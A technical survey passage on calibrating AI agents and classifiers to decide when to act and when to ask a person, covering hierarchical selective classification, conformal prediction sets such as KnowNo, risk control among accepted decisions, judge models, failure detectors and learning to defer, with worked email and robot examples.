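A system can choose the level of detail for each decision rather than fixing it in advance. A group of actions is always at least as probable as any action in it, so a system with low confidence in each specific action may still have high confidence in the general course of action.

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024), in *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, illustrate this with a brain scan. A model gives each of three malignant tumour types a probability of 0.33. An ordinary system with a confidence threshold above 0.33 would decline to answer, even though the model gives a total probability of 0.99 that the tumour is malignant. Their method arranges the classes in a tree and adds probabilities from the leaves upwards. It starts at the most probable leaf and climbs until the total reaches the threshold. Raising the threshold can therefore never turn a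 right answer into a wrong one, because every category above a right answer is also right.

Naming a broader category loses detail, and the detail score depends on how many leaves remain possible. Naming one of 1,000 classes scores 1, naming a category that contains ten of them scores 0.67, and naming only the root scores 0. In one image classifier, a threshold of 0.77 cut the error rate from 13% to 4% while keeping a detail score of 0.80.

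Compared with declining to answer, climbing reduced the area under the error-versus-detail curve by an average of 15% across 1,115 classifiers. Choosing the most detailed category above the threshold, anywhere in the tree, reduced it by only 7%. The researchers think climbing does better because it starts from the most probable leaf, which is what the classifiers had learned to identify.

The sums are only as good as the probabilities at the leaves, so the method first applies temperature scaling.

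*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the same idea to long texts. A model splits its text into single claims and states its confidence in each. For each doubtful claim, it writes increasingly vague versions, for example by replacing an exact date of birth with the month and then the year. It keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold and rewrites the text accordingly.

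Compared with deleting doubtful claims, the ordered series reduced the area under the error curve by an average of 20.7% on a set of biographies and 13.2% on a set of general questions. The largest improvement was 35.6%, for GPT-5.2 on the biographies. The improvement over letting the model freely revise doubtful claims was only 7% to 8%. The method can't help with false claims that the model states confidently.

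Both studies deal with statements. A general statement such as "It is a dog" can be a complete answer, but an agent has to choose a specific invoice before it can send one. Suppose the folder contains an original and a corrected March invoice, and the agent gives 0.53 to replying with the first and 0.44 to replying with the second. Its total for replying is 0.97, above the threshold of 0.95, so it can write the reply and ask only which file to attach. That question is much quicker to answer than what to do with the email.

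Sometimes the agent can carry out the coarser act without asking. If it is sure the message should leave the inbox but unsure whether to archive or delete it, it can archive the message, since the manager can still delete it later.

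## Conformal prediction sets as a trigger for asking

In the example with two March invoices, the agent could write the reply itself and ask only which file to attach. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for producing short lists of options, such as these two files. It uses examples with known answers to set a cutoff and keeps every option that passes, so that the list contains the right option with a chosen probability, called coverage. An agent can act when exactly one option remains and ask a person otherwise.

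### Setting the cutoff from labelled examples

*Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) credits Vladimir Vovk and collaborators with pioneering the method in the 1990s. A common version, split conformal prediction, reserves some labelled examples for calibration:

1. Collect N decisions for which someone has marked the right option. Give each a nonconformity score, here 1 minus the probability that the policy gave to the right option.
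2. Choose ε, the share of misses to allow. Sort the scores and take the kth smallest, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score q̂.
3. For each new decision, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q̂.

Suppose that, for nine past emails, the policy assigned these probabilities to the right action: 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 and 0.15. For 80% coverage, k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8. The eighth smallest score is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, so the probability cutoff is 0.40.

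| Probabilities on a new email | Options in the set | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 | 1 | Acts |
| 0.53, 0.44, 0.03 | 2 | Asks |
| 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 1 | Acts |
| 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 0 | Asks |

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the ten emails, nine old and one new, is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new email's score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so it is among the eight lowest with probability 0.8. This holds even if the policy's probabilities are inaccurate.

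Calibration can therefore correct a distortion that affects every menu in the same way. On the earlier menu of 50 options, the best option had a probability of 0.29 and each of the others had 0.014. With a fixed threshold of 0.95, the policy would defer every such decision, but a cutoff calibrated on these menus might be 0.1, which only the best option passes.

The third row of the table shows a weakness. The agent acts on an option with a probability of only 0.45, because the rule requires just that the best option pass the cutoff and the second-best fail it.

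### KnowNo's five options

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that uses a language model as the planner and conformal sets to decide when a robot should ask. For example, someone might tell the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a metal bowl and a plastic one on the counter.

1. The language model reads a description of the scene, the instruction and some examples, then drafts four different next steps.
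2. The system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order.
3. The model chooses a letter from A to E, and the system records the probability of each letter.
4. The options above the cutoff form the set. If there is exactly one, the robot carries it out. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, supplies the missing action if the unlisted option is right, or stops the robot if the set doesn't contain the right option.

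This design removes several distortions before calibration starts. Every menu has five entries, and every option is a single token, so neither the number of options nor their length in words can affect the score. Asking the model for different steps also discourages duplicates. Ren and colleagues compare the drafting step to semantic entropy, which groups duplicates only after sampling. Granularity depends on what the model drafts, since its four options could involve four different objects or four ways of moving the same one.

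The researchers tested the effect of length by keeping the drafted options but replacing the letter's probability with a score for the whole sentence. The task was to move blocks and bowls in a simulator, with a target success rate of 85%. The last three columns show how often the robot asked for help.

| Ambiguity in the instruction | Variance of option length | Letter | Product of token probabilities | Perplexity |
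|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object ("receptacle" for a bowl) | 1.52 | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| Direction ("next to") | 2.81 | 69% | 82% | 88% |
| Number ("a few blocks") | 8.51 | 79% | 100% | 100% |

Perplexity corrects for length but did no better than the raw product, so the multiple-choice format must also help in some other way. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model's confidence is more accurate in this format.

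Labelling the options with letters also introduces bias. GPT-3.5 favoured D and E over A and B. Conformal calibration compensates for poor confidence scores by asking more questions. In a kitchen task with a target success rate of 85%, it kept GPT-3.5's planning success at 87%, but GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for PaLM-2L, the model used in most of the tests.

The basic guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a developer's one set may fall below the target. Ren and colleagues aim for slightly higher coverage so that at least 99% of calibration sets would meet the target. With 400 examples, a target of 85% requires calibrating for about 89%. Labelling those examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step ones.

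### One cutoff for a whole task

The steps of a task are not exchangeable, because each action changes what the robot sees next. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration example and scores it by the step where the right action has the lowest probability. If the right actions in a three-step task have probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, the score is based on 0.6. A sequence of right actions passes the cutoff exactly when every action passes, so the robot can build its sets one step at a time and have a guarantee for the whole task.

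Longer tasks need higher coverage at each step. If misses were independent, 75% coverage over a whole task would require 91% coverage per step for a three-step task and 98.6% for a twenty-step task. Higher coverage requires a lower cutoff, which leads to larger sets and more questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps the worst-step score but also fine-tunes the planner.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches a chosen level. They adjusted that level so that both methods had the same planning success in simulation, then ran both on real robots. In the tabletop task, an arm sorted three toy foods by a person's partly stated preferences. In the kitchen task, a mobile robot carried out one-step requests such as disposing of a drink.

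| Test | Method | Planning success | Average set size | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | KnowNo | 76% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Tabletop | Simpler rule | 76% | 2.04 | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Tabletop | Never asking | 41% | – | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 2.22 | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen | Simpler rule | 87% | 2.38 | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen | Never asking | 62% | – | 0% |

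KnowNo reduced the rate of human help by 14 percentage points in both tests, measured per step on the tabletop and per trial in the kitchen. But it still asked for help at least once in almost every tabletop trial.

### Asking, acting or retraining

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, presented at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in 2026, introduces a method called uncertainty-aware policy steering that drops this assumption. The robot samples ten possible movement sequences from its policy. A second network predicts what the cameras would see after each sequence, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words. The system merges identical descriptions, adds "none of the above" as an option, and builds a conformal set from the resulting list.

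The robot acts if the set contains a single outcome and asks a question if it contains several. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control, and the corrections become new training data. Merging happens before calibration, so ten slightly different ways of putting a cup in the left bin count as one option. This removes much of the harmless variation that triggers requests for help when a robot relies on disagreement between policies.

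The researchers also changed how they obtain the probabilities. The model first lists what the user might have meant, with a probability for each meaning, and then scores the outcomes under each meaning. Asking for the scores directly made the model overconfident on ambiguous instructions.

The method was tested on a real robot arm that had to place a cup in one of two bins, with 20 ambiguous instructions. The original policy succeeded 35% of the time, and an uncalibrated model choosing among the policy's movements raised this to 50%. Calibrating the model and letting it ask questions raised it to 65%, and retraining on the corrections raised it to 80%. The person had to intervene during 6% of an average run, compared with 16% for a method based on disagreement between policies.

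### An average over the calibration mix

The conformal guarantee holds on average over the kinds of decision in the calibration data. If half the menus have two options and half have twenty, a single cutoff could give 99% coverage on the short menus and 81% on the long ones, which averages 90%. That cutoff is too low for the short menus, so the agent asks too many questions there, and too high for the long menus, so the prediction set often excludes the right action. If the developer connects new tools and 80% of menus now have twenty options, overall coverage falls to 84.6% even if coverage within each group stays the same.

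*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes et al., 2026) measured a similar effect on multiple-choice questions. It controlled the error rate among answered questions rather than coverage, and grouped questions by subject and difficulty rather than menu length. When the mix of groups shifted moderately, a single threshold exceeded the permitted error rate in up to 47% of trials.

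Calibrating each group separately solves the problem for groups known in advance. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this method, which is called Mondrian conformal prediction. If decisions are grouped by menu length, the system computes the cutoff for twenty-option decisions using only other twenty-option decisions. Both groups then have at least 90% coverage, whatever the mix of decisions.

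Calibrating each group separately requires many more labels. A group must contain at least nine examples for a 90% cutoff to exist, and 99 for a 99% cutoff. Coverage also varies more in small groups. With a 90% target and 400 calibration examples, coverage varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Splitting the same examples equally among ten menu lengths raises the standard deviation for each length to about 4.6 points.

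Controlling errors among accepted answers requires even more data. If a threshold accepts 29 answers without a mistake, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 10%, because 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. Salem and colleagues' correction extends this claim to five groups at once by dividing the 5% risk of being wrong among them, so each group needs 44 accepted answers without a mistake.

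Their own method arranges the groups in a tree. It tries the threshold for the narrowest group first and moves to broader ones if necessary, leaving out groups with fewer than 30 examples. For two of the three models, it never exceeded the permitted error rate in 500 trials on a set of science questions. But the share of questions those models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder set, one of them declined every question.

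Menus of the same length can also differ in content. A twenty-option menu could include one plausible action and nineteen implausible ones, several wordings of the same action, or five actions that the manager would approve. A separate cutoff for twenty-option menus still averages over all these cases.

### Coverage and the error rate when acting

Even perfect coverage within every group would not limit the error rate when the agent acts alone, because coverage is averaged over all decisions, including those where a person chooses from the prediction set. Right answers obtained by asking raise that average, so the agent can make more mistakes when it acts alone and still meet the coverage target.

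Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive the exact relationship for decisions with two possible answers. A set with both answers is never wrong and an empty set always is, so all other misses happen when the set has one option:

error rate when acting = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of one-option sets.

On longer menus, sets with several options can also miss the right one, so dividing the permitted miss rate by the share of cases in which the robot acts alone gives an upper limit on its error rate in those cases. In KnowNo's kitchen test, the permitted miss rate was 15% and the robot acted alone in 33% of cases, so the guarantee allows an error rate of up to 0.15/0.33 = 45% when it acts alone. In the tabletop test, the permitted miss rate was 25% and the robot completed 8% of trials without help, so every unaided trial could fail without violating the guarantee.

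These are limits on what the guarantee permits, and the robots may have done much better. But the published success rates combine trials with and without help, so they don't show how often the robots erred when acting alone. In the kitchen, 13% of plans failed, which is compatible with an error rate of 39% when acting alone. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) notes more generally that coverage can be much lower among cases selected for attention than among all cases.

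*Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (Wang, Sun and Dobriban, 2025) introduces a nonconformity score that produces more one-option sets. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B was left with a single answer on 41% of questions, up from 33% with an ordinary cutoff, while coverage stayed at 95%. More one-option sets mean a higher autonomy rate, but the answers in the additional sets could be right or wrong.

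At one extreme, the score produces sets that contain either only the most probable answer or every option. The agent then acts whenever its top probability passes a calibrated threshold, as in ordinary deferral. The full set always contains the right answer, so every miss occurs when the agent acts. On MMLU, this version acted on 45.6% of questions at 95% coverage, so its error rate when acting was about 0.05/0.456 = 11%, more than twice the 5% a reader might infer from the coverage figure.

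### Controlling errors among accepted decisions

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 set the threshold by the error rate among accepted decisions instead of by coverage. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) argues that prediction sets are less useful when a system must give one answer or none.

*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) distinguishes two ways to limit the expected loss from acting. One limits the average over all cases, and the other limits the average over only the cases acted on. If the email agent handles 100 messages and the limit is 5%, the first allows an expected five mistakes whether the agent acts on ten messages or ninety. The second allows about half a mistake in ten actions and four and a half in ninety. The first is suitable when total damage must stay under a fixed limit, while the second corresponds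 to the error rate when the agent acts.

Their method uses calibration data to compute a number E ≥ 0 for each new case such that the expected value of E times the unknown loss is at most 1. If the agent acts only when E is at least 1/α, its expected loss averaged over all cases is at most α, because αE is at least 1 whenever it acts. A procedure from multiple testing limits the expected loss per action instead. The loss can be any number between 0 and 1, so a slightly late reply can count as less serious than a payment to the wrong account.

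*LEC* (2025) rewrites the limit on the error rate as a limit on a running total. If the permitted error rate is α, each wrong accepted action adds 1 − α to the total and each right one subtracts α. The error rate is within the limit when the expected total is zero or less. At α = 0.05, nineteen right accepted actions offset one wrong one.

This total can both rise and fall as the threshold becomes more lenient, which makes calibration risky. The most lenient threshold that passes on the calibration data may pass only because of a chance run of right answers. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) notes that standard conformal risk control can fail arbitrarily badly for non-monotonic losses. The paper's guarantees depend on how stable the chosen threshold is when the data change slightly.

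*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs an exact case in which the rule from *LEC* exceeds its error limit. Its correction starts from a strict threshold that separate data have shown to be safe and allows only a limited move beyond it. The safety margin is the share of cases the strict threshold accepts, multiplied by the difference between the permitted and actual error rates. If the strict threshold accepts half the cases with 2% errors and the limit is 5%, the margin is 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015. With 1,000 calibration examples and this margin known, the paper's tighter bound lets the threshold move past 14 more examples, which would raise the autonomy rate by at most about 1.4 percentage points. In the paper's experiments, the method was also conservative when the margin was small.

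All these methods control the average error rate over the calibration mix. An agent with a 5% error rate across all its actions could still have a rate of 1% on short menus and 12% on long ones, unless the developer also calibrates by group.

### Duplicates and several good actions in the set

If the reply is listed in two wordings with a probability of 0.48 each, both pass a cutoff or both fail it, so the set never contains exactly one of them. At a cutoff of 0.40, both pass, and the manager has to choose between two ways of saying the same thing. With three wordings at 0.32 each, none passes that cutoff, so the set is empty and the agent still asks.

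Calibrating on menus with duplicates doesn't remove these questions and can cause others. If every right action in the nine calibration emails appeared twice, with its probability split equally between the copies, the cutoff would drop from 0.40 to 0.20. On menus without duplicates, options with probabilities between 0.20 and 0.40 would then also enter the set.

The same thing happens when the manager likes two different actions equally. KnowNo's kitchen test included requests such as "Bring me a cola", for which either Coke or Pepsi was acceptable. KnowNo calibrates on the acceptable option with the highest probability, so if Coke has 0.50 and Pepsi 0.40, the example counts as 0.50. The set then contains at least one acceptable option with the chosen probability, and the cutoff stays higher than if KnowNo had used Pepsi's 0.40.

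This choice protects coverage, but if both drinks pass the cutoff, the robot still needlessly asks which one to bring. For tasks with several steps, the proof requires the person to choose the acceptable option that the model ranks highest, so KnowNo lists the options in order of probability and asks the person to pick the first acceptable one.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* instead calibrates on the acceptable option with the lowest probability, which in this example is Pepsi at 0.40. The set should then contain every acceptable option, so the robot doesn't guess an unstated preference, but the cutoff is lower and the sets are larger. Asking the user to choose among acceptable options is worthwhile if users usually have a preference, but a person who would drink either cola gains nothing from being asked.

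### Cutoff sets and cumulative sets on long menus

Ren and colleagues' simpler rule adds options to the set from the most probable down until their total probability reaches a chosen level, instead of applying a cutoff to each option. These sets can become very large on long menus. If the best option has a probability of 0.80 and 999 others share the remaining 0.20 equally, reaching a total of 0.95 takes 750 of those others, so the set has 751 options. A cutoff of 0.05 on each option would keep only the best one. A cutoff of c can never admit more than 1/c options, however long the menu is.

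Wang, Sun and Dobriban compared plain cumulative sets, which are uncalibrated, with RAPS, a calibrated version that penalizes large sets, using a 95% target for both. Each cell shows the average set size, followed by the share of sets with more than one option.

| Model and task | Options | Cumulative | RAPS | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152, photographs | 1,000 | 45.0 / 46% | 3.2 / 60% | 2.3 / 47% |
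| ViT-h-14, photographs | 1,000 | 8.5 / 36% | 1.4 / 31% | 1.3 / 22% |
| ResNet-50, kidney cells | 8 | 3.3 / 87% | 2.8 / 84% | 2.6 / 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 4 | 2.6 / 75% | 2.6 / 78% | 2.4 / 68% |

For ResNet152, the cumulative sets were twenty times as large on average as the cutoff sets, yet about the same share of each had more than one option. An agent would interrupt people about equally often with either, but with the cumulative sets, some of its questions would list hundreds of choices. Average set size is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will ask.

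Cutoff sets also have a disadvantage, because keeping sets small on long menus evidently leaves some kinds of decision poorly covered. When ResNet152's sets were sorted into five size ranges, coverage in the worst range was about 20 percentage points from the target for cutoff sets, compared with 5 for cumulative sets. Since coverage can't exceed 100%, the 20-point gap must be a shortfall, which means coverage in that range was only about 75%.

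In the robot experiments in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, uncalibrated cumulative sets made the robot ask too many questions about clear instructions. Calibrated cumulative sets too often omitted a correct option when instructions were ambiguous. Cutoff sets, combined with the method's list of possible meanings, gave the best balance.

### A conformal cutoff on semantic entropy

Conformal calibration can also set a threshold on a single uncertainty score, without building a set of actions. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) applies it to a version of semantic entropy in which each sampled answer can belong partly to several groups. The method divides the entropy by ln K, where K is now the number of groups, and raises the score when the largest group is small or loosely connected. Calibration then sets a cutoff intended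 to limit the error rate among accepted answers.

In the paper's example, a model gives Sydney as the capital of Australia in nine of ten samples and Canberra in one. With partial membership, the groups have weights of 0.87 and 0.13, and the normalized entropy is 0.55. This is below the cutoff of 0.58, so the system would accept Sydney. Raising the score for weak groups increases it to 0.62, and the system declines to answer. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the full method had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.65 for token entropy.

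Dividing by ln K creates a problem with groups that normalized entropy also has with menu options. If each sample belongs to one group, a 5–5 split of ten samples scores 1.0. A 4–4–1–1 split scores only 0.86, although its answers are more scattered. A fixed cutoff of 0.9 would accept the second case and reject the first.

The adjustment for weak groups also can't catch an error that the model repeats in every sample. When the samples all agree, their normalized entropy u is zero. The adjustment multiplies the odds u/(1 − u), so the score stays at zero.

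## Estimating whether the action is acceptable

Most of the corrections so far start from probabilities that a policy divides among its actions. A developer can instead ask separately whether the responsible human would approve the one action the agent proposes. This question has two possible answers, yes or no, however many actions are available. A judge, which can be the same language model or a separate network, takes the situation and the proposed action as input and outputs s, the probability of "yes". If the judge is calibrated, s estimates q, the quantity in the cost rule, so the email agent's threshold stays at 0.95.

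### The four menu changes again

Suppose the judge is calibrated and sees only the email and the proposed reply. Adding twenty irrelevant options can't change s, because the judge never sees them. A second wording of the reply gets 0.96, like the first, and so does a reply sent in any of the next five minutes, provided the manager doesn't care which. Forwarding the request to accounts also gets 0.96, since the two scores don't have to sum to 1.

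Menu length can still matter, depending on how the agent uses the judge. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 2% of unacceptable actions, independently of one another. If the judge checks only the action the policy has already chosen, menu length has no effect. If the agent instead has the judge score every option and searches for one that passes, a menu with three unacceptable options produces at least one false approval 6% of the time, and a menu with fifty does so 64% of the time. A developer who lets the judge choose the action therefore has to calibrate it on the actions it chooses, not on a random sample.

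### Stable but overconfident

Wang and colleagues tested this kind of self-evaluation on MACE, the benchmark of questions with one to six right answers, by asking Llama 3.1 70B whether its own answer was true. They measured confidence either by the share of "true" verdicts over repeated samples or by the probability of the word "true". In some versions the model also saw other candidate answers. The table gives percentages, and its last column is the AUROC on the full mixture of questions.

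| Right answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 | – |
| Share of "true" verdicts | 79.3 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 75.5 | 63.5 |
| Probability of "true" | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 | 66.7 |
| Share of "true" verdicts, candidates shown | 88.1 | 87.9 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 62.5 |
| Probability of "true", candidates shown | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 87.8 | 71.1 |

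As the number of right answers rose from one to six, agreement among samples fell by 15.4 points, but the share of "true" verdicts fell by only 3.8 points, or 0.2 points when the model saw the candidates. The yes/no question therefore removes most of the distortion from having several right answers.

But a calibrated score would have risen by 13.7 points along with accuracy instead of staying level. Without candidates, the model was overconfident by 31 points on questions with one right answer and by 14 on questions with six, so a fixed threshold would still give different error rates on the two kinds of question. A judge that answered "88%" to everything would be more stable than any of these, but its score would be useless for deciding when to defer.

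All four versions also separated right answers from wrong ones less well than agreement, whose AUROC was 75.3%. Mixing in questions with several answers hurt them too. The best version fell from 76.0% on single-answer questions to 71.1% on the mixture, the same 4.9-point drop as for agreement. Using the probability of "true" worked better than counting verdicts, although the averages are nearly identical. If almost every verdict is "true", a count can't distinguish an answer with a probability of 0.90 from one with 0.99.

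### When the question suggests the answer

One cause of overconfidence is that presenting a claim to a language model can make the model more likely to accept it. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) calls this suggestibility and describes a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan but gives 60% confidence both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. In a test of this explanation, Qwen3-8B separately rated its confidence in ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions. The ratings for a question tended to add up to more when the model had answered it wrongly, which is consistent with the model accepting more claims where it knows less.

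The correction divides the confidence in a claim by the total confidence in that claim and its rivals, unless the total is below 1. The birth year of 1980 then gets a confidence of 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. An entailment model provides two weights that reduce how much some rivals add to the total. One applies to rivals that repeat each other, so that duplicates hardly change the result, and the other to rivals that don't contradict the original claim.

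For an agent's actions, the result depends on how the developer phrases the claims. "The manager would approve a reply" and "the manager would approve forwarding the request" can both be true, so the second weight removes the rival claim and the reply keeps its 0.96. But "the right action is to reply" and "the right action is to forward the request" contradict each other, so the correction lowers the reply's confidence to 0.96/1.92 = 0.5. This brings back the distortion that the yes/no question was meant to avoid.

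The full method has a similar weakness, because it averages the corrected score with agreement among samples. If the agent picks each of the two good actions in 48% of samples, the average is 0.72 even with the better phrasing. On trivia questions with one right answer, though, the combination had lower calibration error than the best alternative, by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA and 0.092 on the harder SimpleQA.

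### Reading the robot's internal state

Robot models that output only movements can't answer a yes/no question in words, but a second network, called a detector, can learn to answer it. *SAFE* trains a detector on the vector in the robot model's last layer, before the model turns it into action tokens or a movement. The number of bins therefore doesn't enter the detector's score directly, although a robot model retrained with different bins would need a new detector.

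The detector works in three steps:

1. At each time step, a network with one or two layers turns the internal vector into a number between 0 and 1.
2. The detector adds these numbers up as the episode proceeds. The running total is the failure score.
3. Training raises the score throughout failed episodes and lowers it throughout successful ones. It needs only the outcome of each episode, not the moment at which things went wrong.

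The detector's AUROC, averaged over four combinations of robot model and simulated benchmark, was 78 on tasks it had not seen in training and 81 on familiar ones. The variance of ten sampled movements reached 71 on the unseen tasks. A simple comparison of the internal vector with stored vectors from successful and failed episodes reached 74 without training any network, so a lot of the useful information is already easy to read from the internal state. The detector adds less than a millisecond per step, but several other methods beat it on π0-FAST.

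A running total can only grow, so longer episodes get higher scores, and failed episodes tend to be longer. A second version of the detector, which replaces the total with a score that stays between 0 and 1, still reached 77, so episode length alone is unlikely to explain the result.

*SAFE* sets its alarm using functional conformal prediction, which applies conformal prediction to a whole curve instead of a single number. Like Francis-Meretzki and colleagues' method, it uses successful episodes to set a separate limit for each time step, so that false alarms don't accumulate over a long task. *SAFE*'s limit is the average score at that step plus a margin.

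This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so it doesn't determine how often the policy fails when it acts. Suppose the detector catches 60% of failures and raises a false alarm in 5% of successful episodes. If 15% of episodes fail, as is typical for these models on familiar tasks, 7% of the episodes without an alarm are failures. On new tasks, 55% of episodes might fail, which would raise that 7% to 34% even if the detector's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. The guarantee may also not hold on new tasks, because the calibration episodes come from familiar ones.

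### A separate correction for each axis

A cheaper approach keeps the action probabilities and learns how they relate to success. Platt scaling, a standard method, replaces a score p with σ(αp + β), where σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and fits α and β to recorded outcomes. Zollo and Zemel fit a separate pair for each of a robot's seven axes and average the results:

confidence = (1/7) Σ σ(α_d p_d + β_d),

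where p_d is the top token probability on axis d. Each term is now a forecast of the same event, the success of the task. The formula therefore averages seven forecasts, whereas multiplying the token probabilities would treat every axis as another chance to fail.

If the gripper's token probability is unrelated to success, its α should be near zero, so the gripper adds nearly the same constant to every score. The correction also accounts for the effect of bin width, as long as the bins stay the same. It can't capture that the gripper matters just before a grasp but not while the arm moves without holding anything, because each axis has one curve for all situations.

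Zollo and Zemel found that separate calibration curves for each axis consistently beat a single curve in results averaged over 1,000 random splits, each with 100 episodes for fitting and 400 for testing. No axis was the best or worst calibrated in every setting, so a developer would have to refit the curves for each model and group of tasks. Another remedy, averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. This treats sensitivity to wording as noise but does not change how the action space is divided.

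### Deferring by expected loss

A yes/no judgment treats all unacceptable actions alike, although deleting a supplier's message is worse than archiving it. Vasilyev, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Conditional Risk*, study a more general target, the expected loss of a model's prediction in a given case. With such estimates, an agent can apply the general form of Chow's rule and ask when

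min R(a) > c,

where R(a) is the expected loss of action a in the current situation, c is the cost of asking, and the minimum runs over the menu.

Adding an option never raises the minimum, and lowers it only if the new option is better than all the others. Adding duplicate or hopeless options therefore cannot trigger a question. The table applies the rule with a loss of 20 for a mistake and 1 for asking.

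| Situation | Two highest choice probabilities | Their expected losses | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to the supplier | 0.96, 0.02 | 0.8, about 20 | Act |
| Reply listed in two wordings | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.8, 0.8 | Act |
| Reply or forward to accounts | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.8, 0.8 | Act |
| Pass an obstacle on the left or right | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 | Act |
| Put a part of unknown colour in the red or blue bin | 0.50, 0.50 | 10, 10 | Ask |

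The obstacle and bin cases have identical choice probabilities but different expected losses, because expected loss also depends on what happens if the robot picks the other option.

That information has to come from somewhere. One of the two methods that Vasilyev and colleagues compare estimates the probability p(k) that each option k is the right one, then computes

R(a) = Σ ℓ(a, k) p(k),

where ℓ(a, k) is the loss from choosing a when k was right. This can use ordinary choice probabilities if the loss table is good enough. Suppose a policy gives 0.48 each to replying and forwarding, and the table records no loss for confusing the two. The expected loss of replying is then 0.48 × 0 + 0.48 × 0 + 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. For the bins, the table records a loss of 20 for confusing red with blue, and the result is 10. In effect, the loss table groups the actions that a person would consider interchangeable.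 Someone has to fill it in, and for Paul's 729 configurations it would have 531,441 entries.

The other method trains a network to predict losses directly from recorded cases. It needs no table, but each case shows only the loss of the action taken. In an experiment with small photographs in ten classes, a weak classifier had an average loss of 1.30. Networks trained from scratch to predict its loss were off by 2.36 to 2.77 on average, worse than always predicting zero, which would have been off by 1.30. Reusing features from a trained classifier reduced the error to 1.09, and estimating the class probabilities with a strong classifier reduced it to 0.28. Each photograph had one right label, which favours the method based on probabilities.

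Expected loss is even harder to estimate when disasters are rare. If one action in a thousand causes a loss of 5,000, the expected loss is 5 and the agent should ask every time. But a record of 500 such actions has a 61% chance of containing no disasters, and a network trained on such a record would learn that the action is safe. A decision rule based on expected loss doesn't depend on how the available actions are listed, but it still needs an accurate estimate of the loss.

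### "Ask" as one more action

A developer can add "ask the manager" to the policy's available actions and let the policy choose it, instead of computing a confidence score. GLiDE does something similar for knowledge questions, where "I don't know" is an ordinary option alongside the answers. Allahyar and colleagues distinguish this approach from a threshold that the application applies afterwards, and note that a developer can combine the two.

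An "ask" option inside a softmax loses probability as options are added, just as any other option does. If it replaced the best option on the earlier menu of 50, an agent that samples its actions would ask only 29% of the time. Splitting a different action can have the opposite effect and make an agent ask when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose a policy gives 0.6 to replying and 0.4 to asking, and the agent takes the most probable action, so it replies. If the reply is split into two wordings with 0.3 each, the agent asks.

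Combining the "ask" option with a confidence threshold can also count the same doubt twice. If "ask" takes 10% of the probability and the other options keep their proportions, the probability of replying drops from 0.96 to 0.86. Replying is still the most likely action, but the case now goes to a person because 0.86 is below the threshold of 0.95.

Training an "ask" option together with the others causes another problem. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) examines a widely used method from Mozannar and Sontag (2020). The method adds "defer" to a classifier's options and trains all of them through one softmax. The training loss rewards probability on the right class and, whenever the human expert was right, on "defer" as well. Let w be the probability that the expert is right in a given case.

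1. The classes have probabilities of being right that sum to 1, and these act as their weights in the expected loss. "Defer" has a weight of w.
2. The loss is lowest when the softmax probabilities are proportional to the weights, which sum to 1 + w.
3. "Defer" therefore gets a probability of w/(1 + w).

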